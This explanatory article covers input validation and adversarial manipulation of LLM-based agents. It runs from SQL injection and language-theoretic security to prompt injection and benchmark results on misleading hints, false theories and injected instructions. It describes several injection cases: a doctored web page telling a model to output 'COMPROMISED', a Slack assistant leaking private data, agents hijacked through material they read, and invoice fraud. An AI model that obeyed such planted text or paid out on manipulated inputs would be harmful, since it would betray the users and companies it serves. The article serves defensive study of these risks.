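# Input validation and adversarial manipulation of inputs to highly capable AI systems

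## What an AI system takes in, and what it means to check it

Input validation means checking what a program receives before the program acts on it. Programmers have done this for decades because a program that works on the data its designers expected may crash, give a wrong result or run a stranger's commands when it receives something else. Systems built on large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, need the same protection but take in a much wider range of material, such as letters, web pages, photographs and search results. Some of that material is wrong by accident, and people have written or altered some of it to steer the system. An input, in this sense, is anything a system takes in while in use, as opposed to its training data.

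Suppose a company asks an assistant to pay a supplier's latest invoice. The assistant is an agent, a model that uses tools such as search, email or code execution over several steps. It opens the supplier's email, reads the attached PDF, looks up the supplier in the company's accounts database, and then calls a payment tool with an amount and an account number. If the PDF gives a different bank account from the one in the database, and the email contains the sentence "We have changed banks; please use the account below," the assistant has to choose between the two accounts using only what it has read.

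### Who can write to each input

The email, the PDF and the record are only part of what the model reads. Software around the model assembles all of its input into one sequence, called the context, which the model reads before it produces its next output. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five parts of the context: system instructions, user instructions, documents, tool definitions and tool results. The context can also include stored memory, images and sensor readings.

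| Input | In the invoice task | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The company's payment rules | The developer and the company |
| User's request | "Pay the latest invoice" | The employee, or anyone using the employee's account |
| Email | The supplier's covering message | Anyone who knows the address |
| Retrieved document | The PDF invoice | The supplier, and anyone able to replace the file on its way |
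| Database record | The supplier's bank account and past orders | Accounts staff, and any program with write access |
| Tool definitions and results | The payment tool's description; an exchange rate | Whoever runs the tool or supplies its data |
| Stored memory | A note that this supplier bills quarterly | The assistant, and indirectly the author of whatever it summarised |
| Images and sensor readings | A photographed delivery note; a warehouse scale | Whoever controls the scene or the device |

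MITRE's *CWE-20*, the entry on faulty input validation in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, lists email, files and databases among the places where untrusted input can enter a program, and warns that it may also come indirectly, through calls to other systems. For example, if a clerk copied a bank account number from an email into a company's database, the email's sender in effect wrote that record, even though it looks like the company's own data. This is why it is important to have provenance, a record of where an input came from and who could have altered it.

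### Validation, sanitisation and detection

Validation means checking an input against stated requirements, then accepting, rejecting or querying it. For the invoice, a short program can check that the lines add up to the total, that the purchase order exists and that the bank account matches the one on file. If the account doesn't match, it is sensible to query the invoice rather than reject it, by phoning the supplier on a number that did not come from the email.

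Sanitisation means changing an input to remove harmful or meaningless parts before the model reads it. Software might pass on only the text that a person would see on the printed invoice and drop scripts, hidden layers and white text on a white background. This may also remove something that matters, such as a footnote on payment terms in very pale grey.

Detection means estimating whether an input is faulty or manipulated, either from the input itself or from its effects on the model. A detector might give the supplier's email a high score because the sending domain is a week old and the amount is four times the usual one. Someone has to decide what score stops the payment, and because the score is only an estimate, some honest invoices will be stopped too.

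Programmers often use "validation" and "sanitisation" as synonyms, as the computer scientist Erik Poll complains. In *LangSec revisited*, Poll (2018) gives a good reason for distinguishing them: the right way to sanitise a text depends on where it is going. The same string may end up in a file path, a web address, a database query or a web page, and different characters are dangerous in each. The web language PHP once had a setting that put a backslash before certain characters in all incoming data, whatever its destination. Programmers took a while to agree that this was a bad idea, and PHP's developers removed the setting in 2012. An assistant's designers know even less about the destination, because a line from the email could become part of a summary, a search query or a payment.

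### How ordinary software checks input

Most programs first check that an input has the right format. MDN's *Input validation*, a guide for web developers, calls this syntactic validation and distinguishes it from semantic validation, which checks that the content lies within expected bounds. If a program requires digits, "twelve hundred" fails the syntactic check. An invoice for minus 1,200 euros passes that check but fails the semantic one. Programmers do much of the syntactic validation with types, the labels a programming language uses to distinguish numbers, dates and text. For larger pieces of data, they write a schema, which lists the required fields and the type and range of each.

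Rules about content can be written as allow-lists, which accept only what they name, or as block-lists, which accept everything except what they name. MDN prefers allow-lists because they refuse inputs that nobody anticipated. MITRE gives the example of "boat" entered in a field that expects a colour, which is invalid even though all its letters are permitted. MITRE also advises programmers to check fields against each other, and to validate data from several sources after combining it, because items that pass separately can break a rule together. On an invoice for packaging, for example, a quantity of 900 and a unit price of 900 euros may each be plausible, but a total of 810,000 euros probably isn't.

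Form checks alone did not stop SQL injection, the best-known case of data turning into commands. Programs use the language SQL to query databases. A carelessly written program builds a query by joining its own text to whatever a visitor typed. For example, it might add the typed name to the end of "fetch the balance of the user whose name is". If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the joined text becomes a different command, and the database runs it. The assistant's lookup tool could have this flaw if it pasted the supplier's name from the PDF straight into a query.

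The fix is to use a parameterised query, in which the program first defines the whole command, with a placeholder for the value, and passes the value afterwards. In an example from the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* by OWASP, a software security non-profit, the visitor enters a name followed by a condition that is always true, and the database searches for a user whose name is that entire string. Nobody has to judge whether the visitor is hostile or compile a list of dangerous phrases. Poll explains that parameterised queries reduce what the input can express, so it can only fill the placeholder.

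Parameterised queries have gaps. Table and column names cannot be passed as parameters, so OWASP recommends picking them from an allow-list. It strongly discourages the older practice of escaping, in which the program tries to neutralise special characters one by one. OWASP's *C5* (2018) warns that neither validation nor escaping will help when users may submit formatted web text, so the program has to sanitise the markup. Parameterised queries also do not check whether an input is correct, so a search for the wrong supplier runs without error.

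### Inputs as languages

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, generalises from cases like this one. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues set out the idea in 2011 in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity*. They treat a program's valid inputs as a language, meaning a set of strings defined by a grammar, and the code that receives input as a recogniser, which should accept strings in the language and reject all others. It should do this before the program acts on the input, hence the LangSec slogan "Full Recognition Before Processing!" The paper's central claim is that designers can make a system much safer by keeping its input language simple to parse, and that a system whose valid inputs have no simple parser "cannot in practice be made secure".

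"Simple" here refers to a language's place in the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the machine needed to recognise them. A regular language, such as invoice numbers made of two letters and six digits, needs only a machine with a fixed amount of memory. A context-free language allows nesting, such as lists inside lists, and needs memory that grows with the depth of the nesting. At the far end are undecidable languages, for which no procedure can always determine in finite time whether an input belongs to the language. LangSec advises using only regular and context-free languages.

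The theory explains a common failure. Developers used to screen SQL with regular expressions, which are search patterns suited to regular languages, but SQL allows nesting, which regular expressions can't fully describe. SQL later gained a feature that made it Turing-complete, or able to express any computation, and Sassaman and colleagues call validation of the full language hopeless from then on. That is a little too strong, since compilers routinely check the grammar of Turing-complete languages, but no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program in such a language will do when it runs. The remedy Sassaman and colleagues propose is still sound. They recommend defining the small part of SQL that an application needs and generating a parser for that part alone.

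The supplier's PDF does badly by this standard. In *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) name PDF as an undecidable format, partly because a PDF can contain JavaScript programs. Complicated formats also lead different programs to read the same file differently. In one case they describe, a security certificate listed several website names. The OpenSSL library returned only the first, while the Firefox browser accepted the certificate for every possible name. A clerk's PDF viewer and the assistant's text extractor can disagree about an invoice in the same way. A company can avoid much of this trouble by asking suppliers for structured data with fixed fields, but the LangSec founders concede that even a provably correct parser does not make a system unexploitable.

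### Why a language model cannot simply do the same

A parameterised query works because the database receives the command and the value separately, but a language model has only one channel for instructions and data. Software splits the whole context into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model processes them all through one mechanism, attention, which lets any token influence the result. Shbita and colleagues point out that this mechanism has no built-in distinction between an instruction to carry out and data to read. The model therefore receives the company's payment rules and the stranger's email as the same kind of input.

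Prompt injection places text in an input so that the model obeys it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that it is dangerous to treat the two attacks as alike, as many security professionals do. Databases distinguish instructions from data, and the fix for SQL injection enforces that distinction. In a model "there is only ever 'next token'", so measures that mark or rank parts of the context try to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare, but David C thinks prompt injection may never be fixable in the same way, and that designers should therefore limit what a system can do if an injection succeeds.

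Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn the observation into a theorem. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, an embedding, and uses the same conversion for trusted and untrusted text. Someone who sees one such representation, and knows that the two sources are equally likely, must guess which it came from. The best possible guesser errs with probability

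½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce the same distribution of representations and 1 if the two distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the guesser is wrong 5% of the time. Only at exactly 1 does the error vanish, and the word "pay" has the same embedding in the company's rules as in the email, so for embeddings TV stays below 1.

The argument is weaker for the model's deeper layers, where each representation also carries information about position and surroundings, because Pant and colleagues assume the overlap there instead of deriving it. Their result also rules out only a guarantee. It does not estimate how often attacks succeed, and it does not cover designs that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders or leave authorisation to software outside the model. They compare the problem to that of ordinary computers,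 which keep programs and data in one memory. Attackers exploited that arrangement too, and engineers needed roughly three decades to contain the problem with layered defences, including hardware that prevents data from running as code. The organisers of *Foundations of Language Model Security*, a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, still list the missing separation among the questions for research.

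A separate channel would not solve the whole problem, because natural language has no grammar that separates safe meanings from unsafe ones. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes natural language as serving at once as "data, instruction, policy, evidence, and executable plan". CERT.at (2025), Austria's national computer emergency team, gives the example of dictating the manual for a speech-to-text program. The manual has to contain the phrase "delete last word", and the program should type the phrase rather than carry it out. An invoice is harder to handle because it is itself a request, and the assistant is supposed to act on part of it. The message "We have changed banks; please use the account below" may be a routine notice from a supplier that has changed banks or an attempt at fraud, and a recogniser that looks only at the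 words cannot distinguish the two because the words are identical.

A designer also cannot count on a small program to spot harmful requests by their meaning. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, under a cryptographic assumption, some models have harmful prompts that no filter using much less computation than the model can reliably tell from ordinary ones. This rules out a low-computation filter that works for every model, but the proof concerns specially constructed models, so it does not show that filters fail on any particular product.

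Ordinary validation still works when an input has a narrow form. *CWE-1427*, the prompt injection entry in MITRE's weakness catalogue, describes an application that pastes two catalogue numbers into a prompt. An attacker can add instructions after the second number, but a one-line check that each field contains only a catalogue number stops this. The same kind of check would work for an invoice number, but not for the body of the email, which may legitimately say almost anything.

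A model's outputs can also have a narrow form. *AI Security is a LangSec Problem* (von Hippel and Miyazono, 2025) argues that designers should check tool calls and other structured outputs against a formal specification. At one company that routes requests to language models, about 33% of requests involved tool calls and 21% involved structured outputs. Hugo O'Connor extended the idea to messages between agents with CBCL, a language he presented at the 2026 LangSec workshop. Agents can add to its vocabulary as they go, but every message, extensions included, stays within a context-free grammar that a simple parser can fully recognise.

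The payment tool can require a positive amount below a set limit, a known currency and a correctly formatted account number. A payment to a fraudster's account can meet all of these requirements. Comparing the account on the invoice with the one on file would catch it, provided that record is correct.

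## Why better reasoning makes input quality matter more

Suppose the account number on file is wrong too, because a clerk mistyped it or a fraudster had it changed. The assistant can find that the two numbers match, apply every payment rule correctly and still send the money to the wrong place. A smarter assistant might well do the same. Better reasoning removes the mistakes a system makes itself, but not necessarily those already in its inputs, so bad inputs can come to cause most of the remaining errors.

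### How the share grows

Let q be the probability that the inputs to a task are right, and r the probability that the system reasons correctly from them. If the two are independent, and wrong inputs always produce a wrong answer, the answer is right with probability

q × r

The table holds q at 0.95 and improves only the reasoning.

| Reasoning correct (r) | Wrong answers in 10,000 tasks | Tasks with bad inputs | Bad inputs' share of wrong answers |
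|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 3,350 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.90 | 1,450 | 500 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 975 | 500 | 51% |
| 0.99 | 595 | 500 | 84% |

The share of errors caused by bad inputs rises from 15% to 84%, even though every row has the same number of tasks with bad inputs, 500. If a company finds that bad data now causes most of its assistant's errors, its data may be no worse than before.

As reasoning improves, input quality becomes the main thing left to fix, although the gain from fixing it grows only slightly in absolute terms. Perfect inputs would raise accuracy by r(1 − q), which is 3.5 percentage points at r = 0.70 and just under 5 at r = 0.99. The gain is smaller for the weaker system because it would still get some of those tasks wrong. Perfect reasoning would raise accuracy by q(1 − r), which is 28.5 points for the weaker system and less than 1 for the stronger.

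Most tasks also depend on more than one input. If a task needs 20 inputs, each independently right 99% of the time, all 20 are right only 82% of the time. To bring q back to 0.95, each input would have to be right about 99.74% of the time. This calculation is somewhat pessimistic, since errors often come in clusters and not every input affects the answer. But capable agents tend to get longer tasks, which usually involve more reading, so q may fall while r rises.

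### Whether the system can repair a bad input

The formula treats every wrong input as fatal, which is too strict. A clerk who reads an invoice dated 2062 will usually assume that someone meant 2026. Let c be the chance that a system gets past a bad input, either by correcting it or by rightly ignoring it. Accuracy is then

r × (q + (1 − q) × c)

If 95% of a system's inputs are sound, catching and correcting 80% of the bad ones helps as much as raising the sound share to 99%. If the system caught and corrected every bad input, the only remaining errors would come from its reasoning.

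The main dispute is whether c rises with capability. There are good reasons to expect it to, since a stronger model knows more facts to check a claim against and is better at noticing when two documents disagree. But it is also better at working out what a text implies and following those implications through, even when the text is wrong. Some bad inputs also contain no sign of error. Reasoning alone cannot reveal a supplier's true account number, or show that a tool has returned last week's exchange rate without an error message. In such cases, the most an assistant can do is ask someone.

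A system that tries to repair its inputs will also sometimes override good ones, which the formula leaves out. If it does this with probability f, accuracy becomes r × (q(1 − f) + (1 − q)c). At q = 0.95, right inputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so each percentage point of f cancels 19 points of c. An assistant that "corrects" 3% of good invoices needs a c of 0.57 just to be as accurate as one that never changes its inputs.

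### More authority and fewer checks

A separate argument, which does not depend on c, is that people give capable systems more to do and check them less. Suppose an assistant with r = 0.70 drafts payments, and a clerk reviews every draft and catches 90% of the mistakes. Out of 10,000 payments, 335 wrong ones go out. The company then buys an assistant with r = 0.99 and trusts it enough to stop the reviews. The new assistant makes far fewer mistakes, but because nobody catches them, 595 wrong payments go out, 500 of which had bad inputs.

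These numbers are invented, and the company could keep the clerk, so that about 60 wrong payments would go out. The outcome depends on how people behave, so better reasoning does not make it inevitable. The clerk would probably also catch a smaller share of the input errors than of the other errors. Someone rereading the working can spot an arithmetic slip, but a false account number looks fine unless the reviewer checks a source that the assistant did not use.

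Mistakes also do more harm when an AI system has more authority to act. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, compares self-driving cars with agents that browse, send emails and upload code, because errors by either have consequences in the world. It adds that a hostile party may control some of what an agent reads, which is rarely a problem for cars. The paper cites a demonstration on Slack's AI assistant, in which a message in a public channel was enough to extract confidential data from private ones.

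### False hints in science questions

The most direct evidence on c comes from *PHRBENCH* (2026), an October study of 18 models. It used 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. GPT-4o wrote one true hint and several false ones for each question, 3,900 false hints in all, and the researchers checked the hints by hand and with another model. Each model answered every version of each question ten times. In one question, the models had to pick which of four alcohols has the highest boiling point. The false hint was that branching raises the boiling point by strengthening the forces between molecules, when it generally weakens them.

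The false hints lowered accuracy by 7.7 percentage points on average, and by more in larger models. *PHRBENCH* calls this a "strong-model trap". But a model that gets more questions right has more right answers to lose, so the loss as a share of each model's own accuracy is at least as informative. That measure also fits the formula. Accuracy is r when every hint is true and r × c when every hint is false, so the ratio of the second to the first estimates c, and the proportional loss estimates 1 − c.

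| Model (B = billion parameters) | Accuracy, true hint | Accuracy, false hint | Points lost | Share lost | Responses correcting the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 4.0 | 16.3% | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 44.5% | 38.0% | 6.5 | 14.6% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 46.8% | 39.6% | 7.2 | 15.4% | 20.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.2% | 44.2% | 8.0 | 15.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.0% | 43.8% | 2.2 | 4.8% | 25.6% |
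| Qwen3 32B | 48.5% | 41.0% | 7.5 | 15.5% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 58.2% | 47.4% | 10.8 | 18.6% | 39.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.2% | 31.9% | 2.3 | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.4% | 40.9% | 7.5 | 15.5% | 19.2% |
| GLM-4 9B | 32.3% | 22.4% | 9.9 | 30.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.5% | 48.3% | 7.2 | 13.0% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6% | 44.7% | 16.9 | 27.4% | 3.7% |

In the Qwen2.5 family, the loss in points doubles from the smallest model to the largest, but the proportional loss stays near 15% or 16%, so c is about 0.85 at every size. In Qwen3, the proportional loss grows with size from about 5% to 19%, and Llama 3.1 shows a similar rise. GPT-5.2 has the highest accuracy of the 18 models with true hints, but with false hints it falls below GPT-4o-mini, a much weaker model. The largest proportional loss belongs to GLM-4 9B, one of the small models. These figures give no support to the hope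 that c rises reliably with scale, but they do not establish that it always falls.

The result is also weaker because the researchers compared false hints with true hints rather than with the question without a hint. For the alcohols, the true hint is that branching generally reduces a molecule's surface area and can weaken the attraction between molecules, which nearly gives the answer. The measured loss therefore combines the harm done by a false hint with the loss of a helpful one. If larger models make better use of true hints, their measured loss will be larger even if false hints mislead them no more than they mislead small models.

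It is also debatable whether the models were wrong to follow some of the hints. Each hint appears as a premise before the question, and people taking an exam normally accept its premises. In one programming question, the hint is that the first of two numbers will never exceed the second. A programmer would usually be right to rely on that, but one of the examples in the question contradicts it. Hints like this, plausible in general but false in the particular case, lowered scores in the three sciences the most, by 9.4 points on average. Flat contradictions of known rules lowered them by 7.4 points, and discredited theories, such as the ether, by only 1.8. So c depends heavily on the kind of error and is lowest where the model has to check the particular case.

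The last column of the table is the best counterevidence. The researchers sorted responses by whether they accepted the false hint, worked around it, or identified and corrected it. Larger models correct the hint more often in all three families, with the rate rising from 8% to 26% in Qwen2.5 and from 26% to 39% in Qwen3. In Qwen3, acceptance also falls, from 47% to 33%.

Larger Qwen3 models accept fewer false hints, yet oddly lose more accuracy to them. The helpful true hints may be part of the explanation. Another part is that a model can correct a hint and still answer wrongly. Even Qwen3 235B both corrected the hint and answered correctly in only 25% of its responses, and 11 of the 18 models did so in fewer than 10%. The labels also depend on what a model writes down. GPT-5.2's answers averaged about 45 tokens, compared with 415 for Qwen3 235B, so they left little room for a visible correction.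 This brevity may partly explain GPT-5.2's low correction rate, but it cannot explain its drop in accuracy.

All of these questions concern public knowledge, such as boiling points and genes, which a model may have learned in training, so repair is easier. The model has no such knowledge of a supplier's bank details or this morning's temperature in a warehouse, so c is likely to be lower for those inputs.

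### False rules taught by example

A false input can also be a pattern. *When Context Misleads* (Li, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) introduces FakeContext-Bench, a benchmark of 700 false theories in seven subjects, with five questions on each. In one example, a user presents a home-made law of mechanics, in which force equals mass times final velocity divided by time, and works through three examples. The user then asks for the actual average net force on a real 4 kg object whose velocity goes from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The textbook answer is 8 newtons, but the home-made law gives 24.

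Li and colleagues report a Reality Rate, the share of textbook answers among responses that gave either the textbook answer or the false one. Leaving out other answers is sensible because a model that gets the arithmetic wrong has not been misled. Six recent models had low scores.

| Model | Reality Rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40.7% |
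| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.6% |

Li and colleagues also tested the Qwen3 base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. Between the 0.6-billion-parameter model and the 14-billion one, accuracy on ICLEval, a test of learning from examples in the context, rose from 45% to 72%, while the Reality Rate fell from 27.6% to 24.1%. Removing the worked examples raised the Reality Rate by 30 points on average. Removing the statement of the theory as well brought the increase to 44 points, but the rate was still only around 70%.

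These results are weaker evidence against scale than they first appear. The drop of 3.5 points is small, and base models are expected to continue patterns. Five of the six recent models also scored well above every Qwen3 base model reported. Because the six come from different developers and were trained differently, their scores can't isolate the effect of capability, but they give little reason to think that greater capability makes things worse.

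A bigger problem is that 24 may not be wrong. In the user's theory, every moving object has a "motion force", which is "its actual average net force". The user then asks for the actual average net force, so by the user's own definition the answer is 24. A careful physicist would probably give both numbers and explain the difference, but the benchmark has no category for that and scores whichever answer the response settles on. In a sample of 100 responses that contained both numbers, human judges decided that 54 had settled on the textbook answer, but the scoring program had credited 7 of those to the false theory. It made no errors in the other direction, so it slightly understates the Reality Rate. FakeContext-Bench shows that models readily adopt a user's framework without objecting, which is dangerous when the framework is false, but it does not show that they can no longer apply the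 correct physics.

### Irrelevant text

Being misled by text irrelevant to the question is harder to excuse. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems, each with and without an irrelevant passage of about 37 words that left the correct answer and the method unchanged. Each model answered each version five times with a request to explain and five times without, which produced 45,402 scored responses. The baseline here is the right one because each problem is compared with the same problem without the passage.

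Accuracy fell by 12.3 percentage points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not detectably reduce the drop. Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection either, because models that reason before answering lost about as many points as the others. The losses are less severe when measured proportionally.

| Type of model | Number | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, with passage | Points lost | Share lost |
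|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

By this measure, c is about 0.83 for models that reason by default and 0.69 for those that cannot reason, so reasoning may well offer some protection. Akimitsu tested the difference in points and found that it was not statistically detectable, but noted that this does not prove the groups are alike. The group that cannot reason has only five models, so the difference in shares is only suggestive.

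One doubt about the design is whether every passage leaves its problem unchanged. The passages are meant to look relevant, and a student might reasonably suppose that an examiner included a detail for a reason. Most readers cannot check, because Akimitsu shares the problems only with researchers who request them, to keep them out of training data.

The experiment also suggests that human reviewers could miss the manipulation. The passage did the most harm on problems that a model had rated as easy in their clean form, reducing accuracy by 17.6 points, compared with 6.1 points on those rated hardest. Part of this gap arises because models failed many of the hard problems even without the passage. But a reviewer short of time is likely to skip the easy problems. A reviewer who did check them would see little wrong, because the models' answers followed from their stated reasoning almost as often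 with the passage as without it (85% compared with 86%). Responses with the passage also used no more tokens and arrived about 12% sooner.

### More time to reason

The strongest evidence that capability helps comes from giving models more computation while they answer. Zaremba and colleagues varied how long two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned before answering. In one test, the model had to answer a factual question using a web page where the researchers had inserted instructions to output "COMPROMISED" instead. With enough reasoning, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) fell to zero in most settings, although the models had not been trained against these particular attacks. A model that could process images also classified deliberately altered pictures more accurately when it reasoned for longer.

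In another test, the models solved arithmetic problems while an attacker filled part of the prompt with worked examples that all gave wrong answers. For any fixed number of examples, the attack success rate tended towards zero as the models did more reasoning. But when the attacker's goal was to make the model give the correct answer multiplied by seven, the success rate rose before it fell. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain amount of computation to carry out the attacker's pattern. The result is small but direct evidence that better reasoning can at first make a model easier to mislead.

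Although these arithmetic attacks resemble FakeContext-Bench, the results are nearly opposite. The models differ, but the difference in instructions probably matters more. In the arithmetic test, the prompt included an instruction to disregard everything between two markers, and the attacker could write only between them. In FakeContext-Bench, nothing marked the false theory as off limits. Zaremba and colleagues list four requirements for a model to respond safely: it must be able to separate the parts of its context, a rule must exist for handling them, the model must know the rule, and it must apply the rule in unfamiliar cases. They acknowledge that their results concern only the last requirement. When the rule itself was vague, as with requests for information that has both harmless and harmful uses, attackers kept finding phrasings that looked acceptable, and more reasoning made little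 difference.

In July 2025, Wu, Xiang and colleagues extended the work to open models in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They set the length of reasoning directly, by cutting it off at a fixed number of tokens or prompting the model to continue. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of inserted instructions with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. Here too the prompts warned the model not to follow other instructions in the data, and Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to that warning.

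They also found conditions under which longer reasoning hurts. If each step of reasoning carries at least some small chance p of producing something harmful, the chance that it happens at least once in L steps is at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If each reasoning step has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of producing something harmful, the chance that at least one step does so is 1% over 100 steps and 55% over 8,000. The final answer may still be harmless, because the model can reverse course before giving it. But if someone can read the reasoning, any secret in it has already leaked, and if the model can call tools while it reasons, a harmful call takes effect at once. In a simulation of such calls, the share of attacks that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning allowance grew from 100 to 8,000 tokens. The model had no real tools and only wrote the calls out as text,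 so the size of the drop may not carry over to a working agent. The decline is still worrying because current agents do call tools while they reason.

A more recent test supports the OpenAI study's finding. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful request across the context, so a model had to combine them to see what the user wanted. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of OpenAI's open gpt-oss models from low to medium, the share of safe responses rose from 72% to 91% in the shortest contexts. Raising the effort to high increased the share only to 92%.

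The text attacks in these studies of reasoning time worked mainly through inserted instructions, misleading examples or harmful requests. The doctored web page still contained the right answer, so the model only had to ignore the inserted text. A false-data attack instead supplies false facts without any instruction, and sound reasoning from those facts leads to the attacker's conclusion. If someone had changed the answer itself, the page would have contained nothing to help the model correct the error, however long it reasoned.

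### What training does to the repair rate

So far, the evidence shows no consistent trend in c as capability grows, and training seems to matter more. Li and colleagues further trained the same base models in three ways. MetaICL trains a model on many tasks presented as worked examples. Symbol Tuning replaces the labels in the examples with arbitrary symbols, so that the model has to rely on the pattern. Their own method, J-ICL (Jurisdiction In-Context Learning), pairs examples whose rule applies to the question with examples whose rule does not. In one pair, the first version counts letters normally. The second includes a user's private "correction" that adds one to every count, a note that nobody has adopted it, and a request for the ordinary count. The model is trained to give the same correct answer to both.

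| Model and training | ICLEval accuracy | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 72.3% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3 14B, MetaICL | 74.0% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3 14B, Symbol Tuning | 77.2% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3 14B, J-ICL | 78.4% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 64.3% | 20.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MetaICL | 68.0% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Symbol Tuning | 64.7% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, J-ICL | 69.3% | 43.3% |

The two best versions of Qwen3 14B are almost equally good at learning from examples, but one is more than four times as likely as the other to keep to the textbook answer. This is cleaner evidence than any comparison between models of different sizes, because both versions start from the same model. It also shows how c can fall as a by-product of progress, when developers train a model to follow its context but never to doubt it.

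A model could score well here by learning to reject anything a user calls private or unofficial. To check, Li and colleagues described each rule once as private and once as official, and said both times that it applied. The trained Qwen3 8B gave the same answer to both versions 97% of the time, so it had not simply learned to distrust the word "private". The training is still only a partial remedy. It did not improve the Reality Rate of Qwen3 4B, and even the best result, 43.3%, means that the model followed false rules more often than not. The researchers tested it only on models of up to 14 billion parameters.

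Tests of prompt injection on newer agents support the same conclusion. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to hijack 13 models through material the agents read while working. All 13 were vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability. Attacks that worked on the most robust models usually worked on the others too, but attacks that worked on less robust models seldom worked on more robust ones.

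*INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark of 19 models, found a higher average compromise rate, at 19.6% of attacked runs when a model judged them and 15.4% under a simpler rule. The two studies are not directly comparable, because the competition counted an attack only if the agent carried out a harmful action and the attack met the concealment rules. No model in *INFUSE* openly refused in more than 1% of runs, so a company cannot count on an agent to report suspicious inputs.

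A high score in mathematics or programming is therefore poor evidence that the invoice assistant has a high c. The company would learn more by altering one fact in half of a few hundred old invoices and giving the whole set to each candidate model. It could then measure how often each model reaches the right result despite an altered fact, and how often it wrongly "corrects" an unaltered invoice.

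## How accidental error differs from deliberate manipulation

A test with randomly altered invoices shows how well the assistant handles accidental errors. A fraudster would change the account number rather than the delivery address, pick an invoice too small for anyone to review, and try again if the first attempt failed. An assistant could therefore do very well on the test and still lose money to a fraudster who had studied it.

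A change to an input is adversarial manipulation if someone chose it for its effect on the system, and an accidental error if nobody did. The altered characters may be identical in both cases, but each requires a different way of measuring the risk.

### Expected loss and worst-case loss

Let L(x) be the loss when the system receives input x, for example the euros it pays to a wrong account. Accidental faults come from a distribution D that ignores how the system works. A clerk's finger slips as often on invoices the assistant handles well as on those it handles badly. The natural measure is therefore the expected loss, which weights the loss from each input by its probability:

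E[L] = Σ D(x) × L(x)

A manipulator starts from some input x and can turn it into any member of a set A(x), the changes within that person's reach. The natural measure is then the maximum loss over that set:

max L(x′), for x′ in A(x)

Suppose an invoice can go wrong in 1,000 equally likely ways. Of these, 999 cost 10 euros each to fix, and one costs 50,000 euros. The expected loss per fault is about 60 euros, and the worst case is 50,000 euros. If the company halves the cost of the 999 cheaper faults, the expected loss falls to about 55 euros, but the worst case is still 50,000 euros.

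The maximum means little until someone specifies A(x), the set of changes an attacker can make to the input. A stranger who can only send email can make fewer changes than an accounts clerk, and if A(x) includes every possible change, every system fails. The maximum is also somewhat pessimistic, since most attackers want money rather than the greatest possible damage to the company.

The classic statement of the difference is *Programming Satan's Computer*, by the Cambridge computer scientists Anderson and Needham. They studied cryptographic protocols, short exchanges of perhaps two to five messages that identify users or authorise payments. They wrote that a network under an opponent's control gives answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment", and contrasted this with programming Murphy's computer, where things go wrong by themselves. Schneier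 (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, adds that engineers already know a good deal about designing for accidental failures, and that security requires them to work out how a thing can be made to fail.

Their examples show how long a flaw can go unnoticed in ordinary use. Researchers took 12 years to notice a serious flaw in one published protocol and 17 years to find an attack on another, which Needham had co-designed. Accidents were unlikely to reveal either flaw, because each attack needs several valid messages in a particular order.

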